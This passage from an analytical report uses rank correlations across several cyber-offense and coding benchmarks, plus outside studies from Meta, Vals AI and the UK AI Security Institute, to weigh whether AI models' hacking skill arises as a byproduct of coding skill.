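| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.0% (3rd) | 55.0% (4th) | 57.1% (4th) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5% (4th) | 62.3% (2nd) | 59.6% (2nd) |

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. For *n* models without ties, the formula is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With four models, this simplifies to 1 − *S*/10.

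Between ExploitGym and FrontierSWE 2, the ranks differ by 2 for Carbon, 1 for Astra, 1 for Argon and 2 for Opus 5.5. The squared differences add up to 10, which gives a rank correlation of 0. Between ExploitGym and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 6, which gives a rank correlation of 0.4.

The models' order on ExploitGym has no correlation with their order on one coding benchmark and a weak correlation, 0.4, with their order on the other. Four models can be arranged in only 24 orders, and nine of those (38%) would give a correlation of at least 0.4, so this result is quite likely to arise by chance. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance one time in 24.

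Tiny differences in score also affect the correlations too much. Astra leads Argon by only 0.4 percentage points on ExploitGym. If a rerun put Argon ahead, the correlation between ExploitGym and FrontierSWE 2 would fall from 0 to −0.6. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by half a point, and reversing them would raise the correlation with ExploitGym from 0.4 to 0.8.

Refusals could have a similar effect. Google ran Carbon on ExploitGym without guardrails, but some Claude models have refused security tasks in Google's earlier tests. If refusals lowered Opus 5.5's score, its last place is weak evidence about its skill. Without Opus 5.5, the correlation is 0.5 with FrontierSWE 2 and 1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, though three models would rank in the same order on both benchmarks by chance one time in six.

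CWE-Bench has a score for a fifth model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came last at 58.0%. Adding it raises CWE-Bench's correlation with Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 0.32 to 0.67 and its correlation with FrontierSWE 2 from −0.32 to 0.10. These correlations aren't reliable, since adding one model changes them this much.

Scores on tests of unrelated skills can easily be highly correlated. On Chartography, a benchmark of image understanding, the order is Carbon, Argon, Astra and Opus 5.5. Its correlation with ExploitGym is 0.8, higher than that of either coding benchmark.

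The four models are also all among the best available. A connection between scores that is obvious across weak and strong models can disappear when every model is strong, because the differences are smaller and more of them are due to chance. So the correlation of 0 doesn't refute the byproduct argument either.

### Results across more models

Tests by other organisations include more models, but they also show that "cyber skill" is not a single quantity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for Meta's CWM and three other downloadable models. The knowledge test is multiple choice, and the last column is the average share of steps completed on Hack The Box machines:

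| Model | Security knowledge | Cybench challenges solved | Hack The Box steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick came first in security knowledge and in Hack The Box steps but last on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b came last in knowledge and first on Cybench. The Cybench scores differ by only a few challenges, so the differences may be luck. But if cyber tests really rank models differently, no single coding score can predict the rankings on all of them.

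Meta built CWM specifically for code and found it competitive with larger models on software engineering benchmarks, but on the cyber tests it scored level with its peers or below them. This is mild evidence against the byproduct argument. However, CWM also had the fewest parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in the general comparison, with 32 billion against over 100 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

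Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* covers many more models and ranks Gemini 4 Argon third, with 77.86%. The top 17 models are within eight percentage points of each other. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5. Either small models have caught up on this kind of task or the test no longer separates strong models well. In both cases, we could infer little about a model's place on the list from a large lead in coding.

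The longest outside record comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading systems, with models released up to October 2025. The Institute estimates how long each cyber task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It doubled about every eight months, a figure the Institute treats as an upper bound on the doubling time.

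Software skills rose over the same period. The best models completed fewer than 5% of the Institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by mid-2025. The Institute, which does not sell models, therefore found the pattern that the byproduct argument predicts.

But the UK AI Security Institute also cites research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing similarly in mathematics and in using a computer by sight. Coding and hacking scores may be rising together because models are getting better at long tasks of every kind. Better agent software is another shared cause. In late 2024, the best outside agent software raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic setup, and such improvements help with hacking too.

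Gemini's cyber gains could well come from general capability rather than coding skill in particular. Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, gives 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 151 for Gemini 3 Flash and 155 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An analyst could test the two explanations by comparing models with the same general score. If the byproduct argument is right, those with better coding scores should also do better at hacking.

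Checking whether cyber scores rise with coding scores would require dozens of models from several companies, all tested with the same harness and number of attempts and with their safeguards off. The check would also have to score finding, repairing and exploiting flaws separately, because a coding score might be a good predictor of how well a model repairs flaws but a poor predictor of how well it exploits them.
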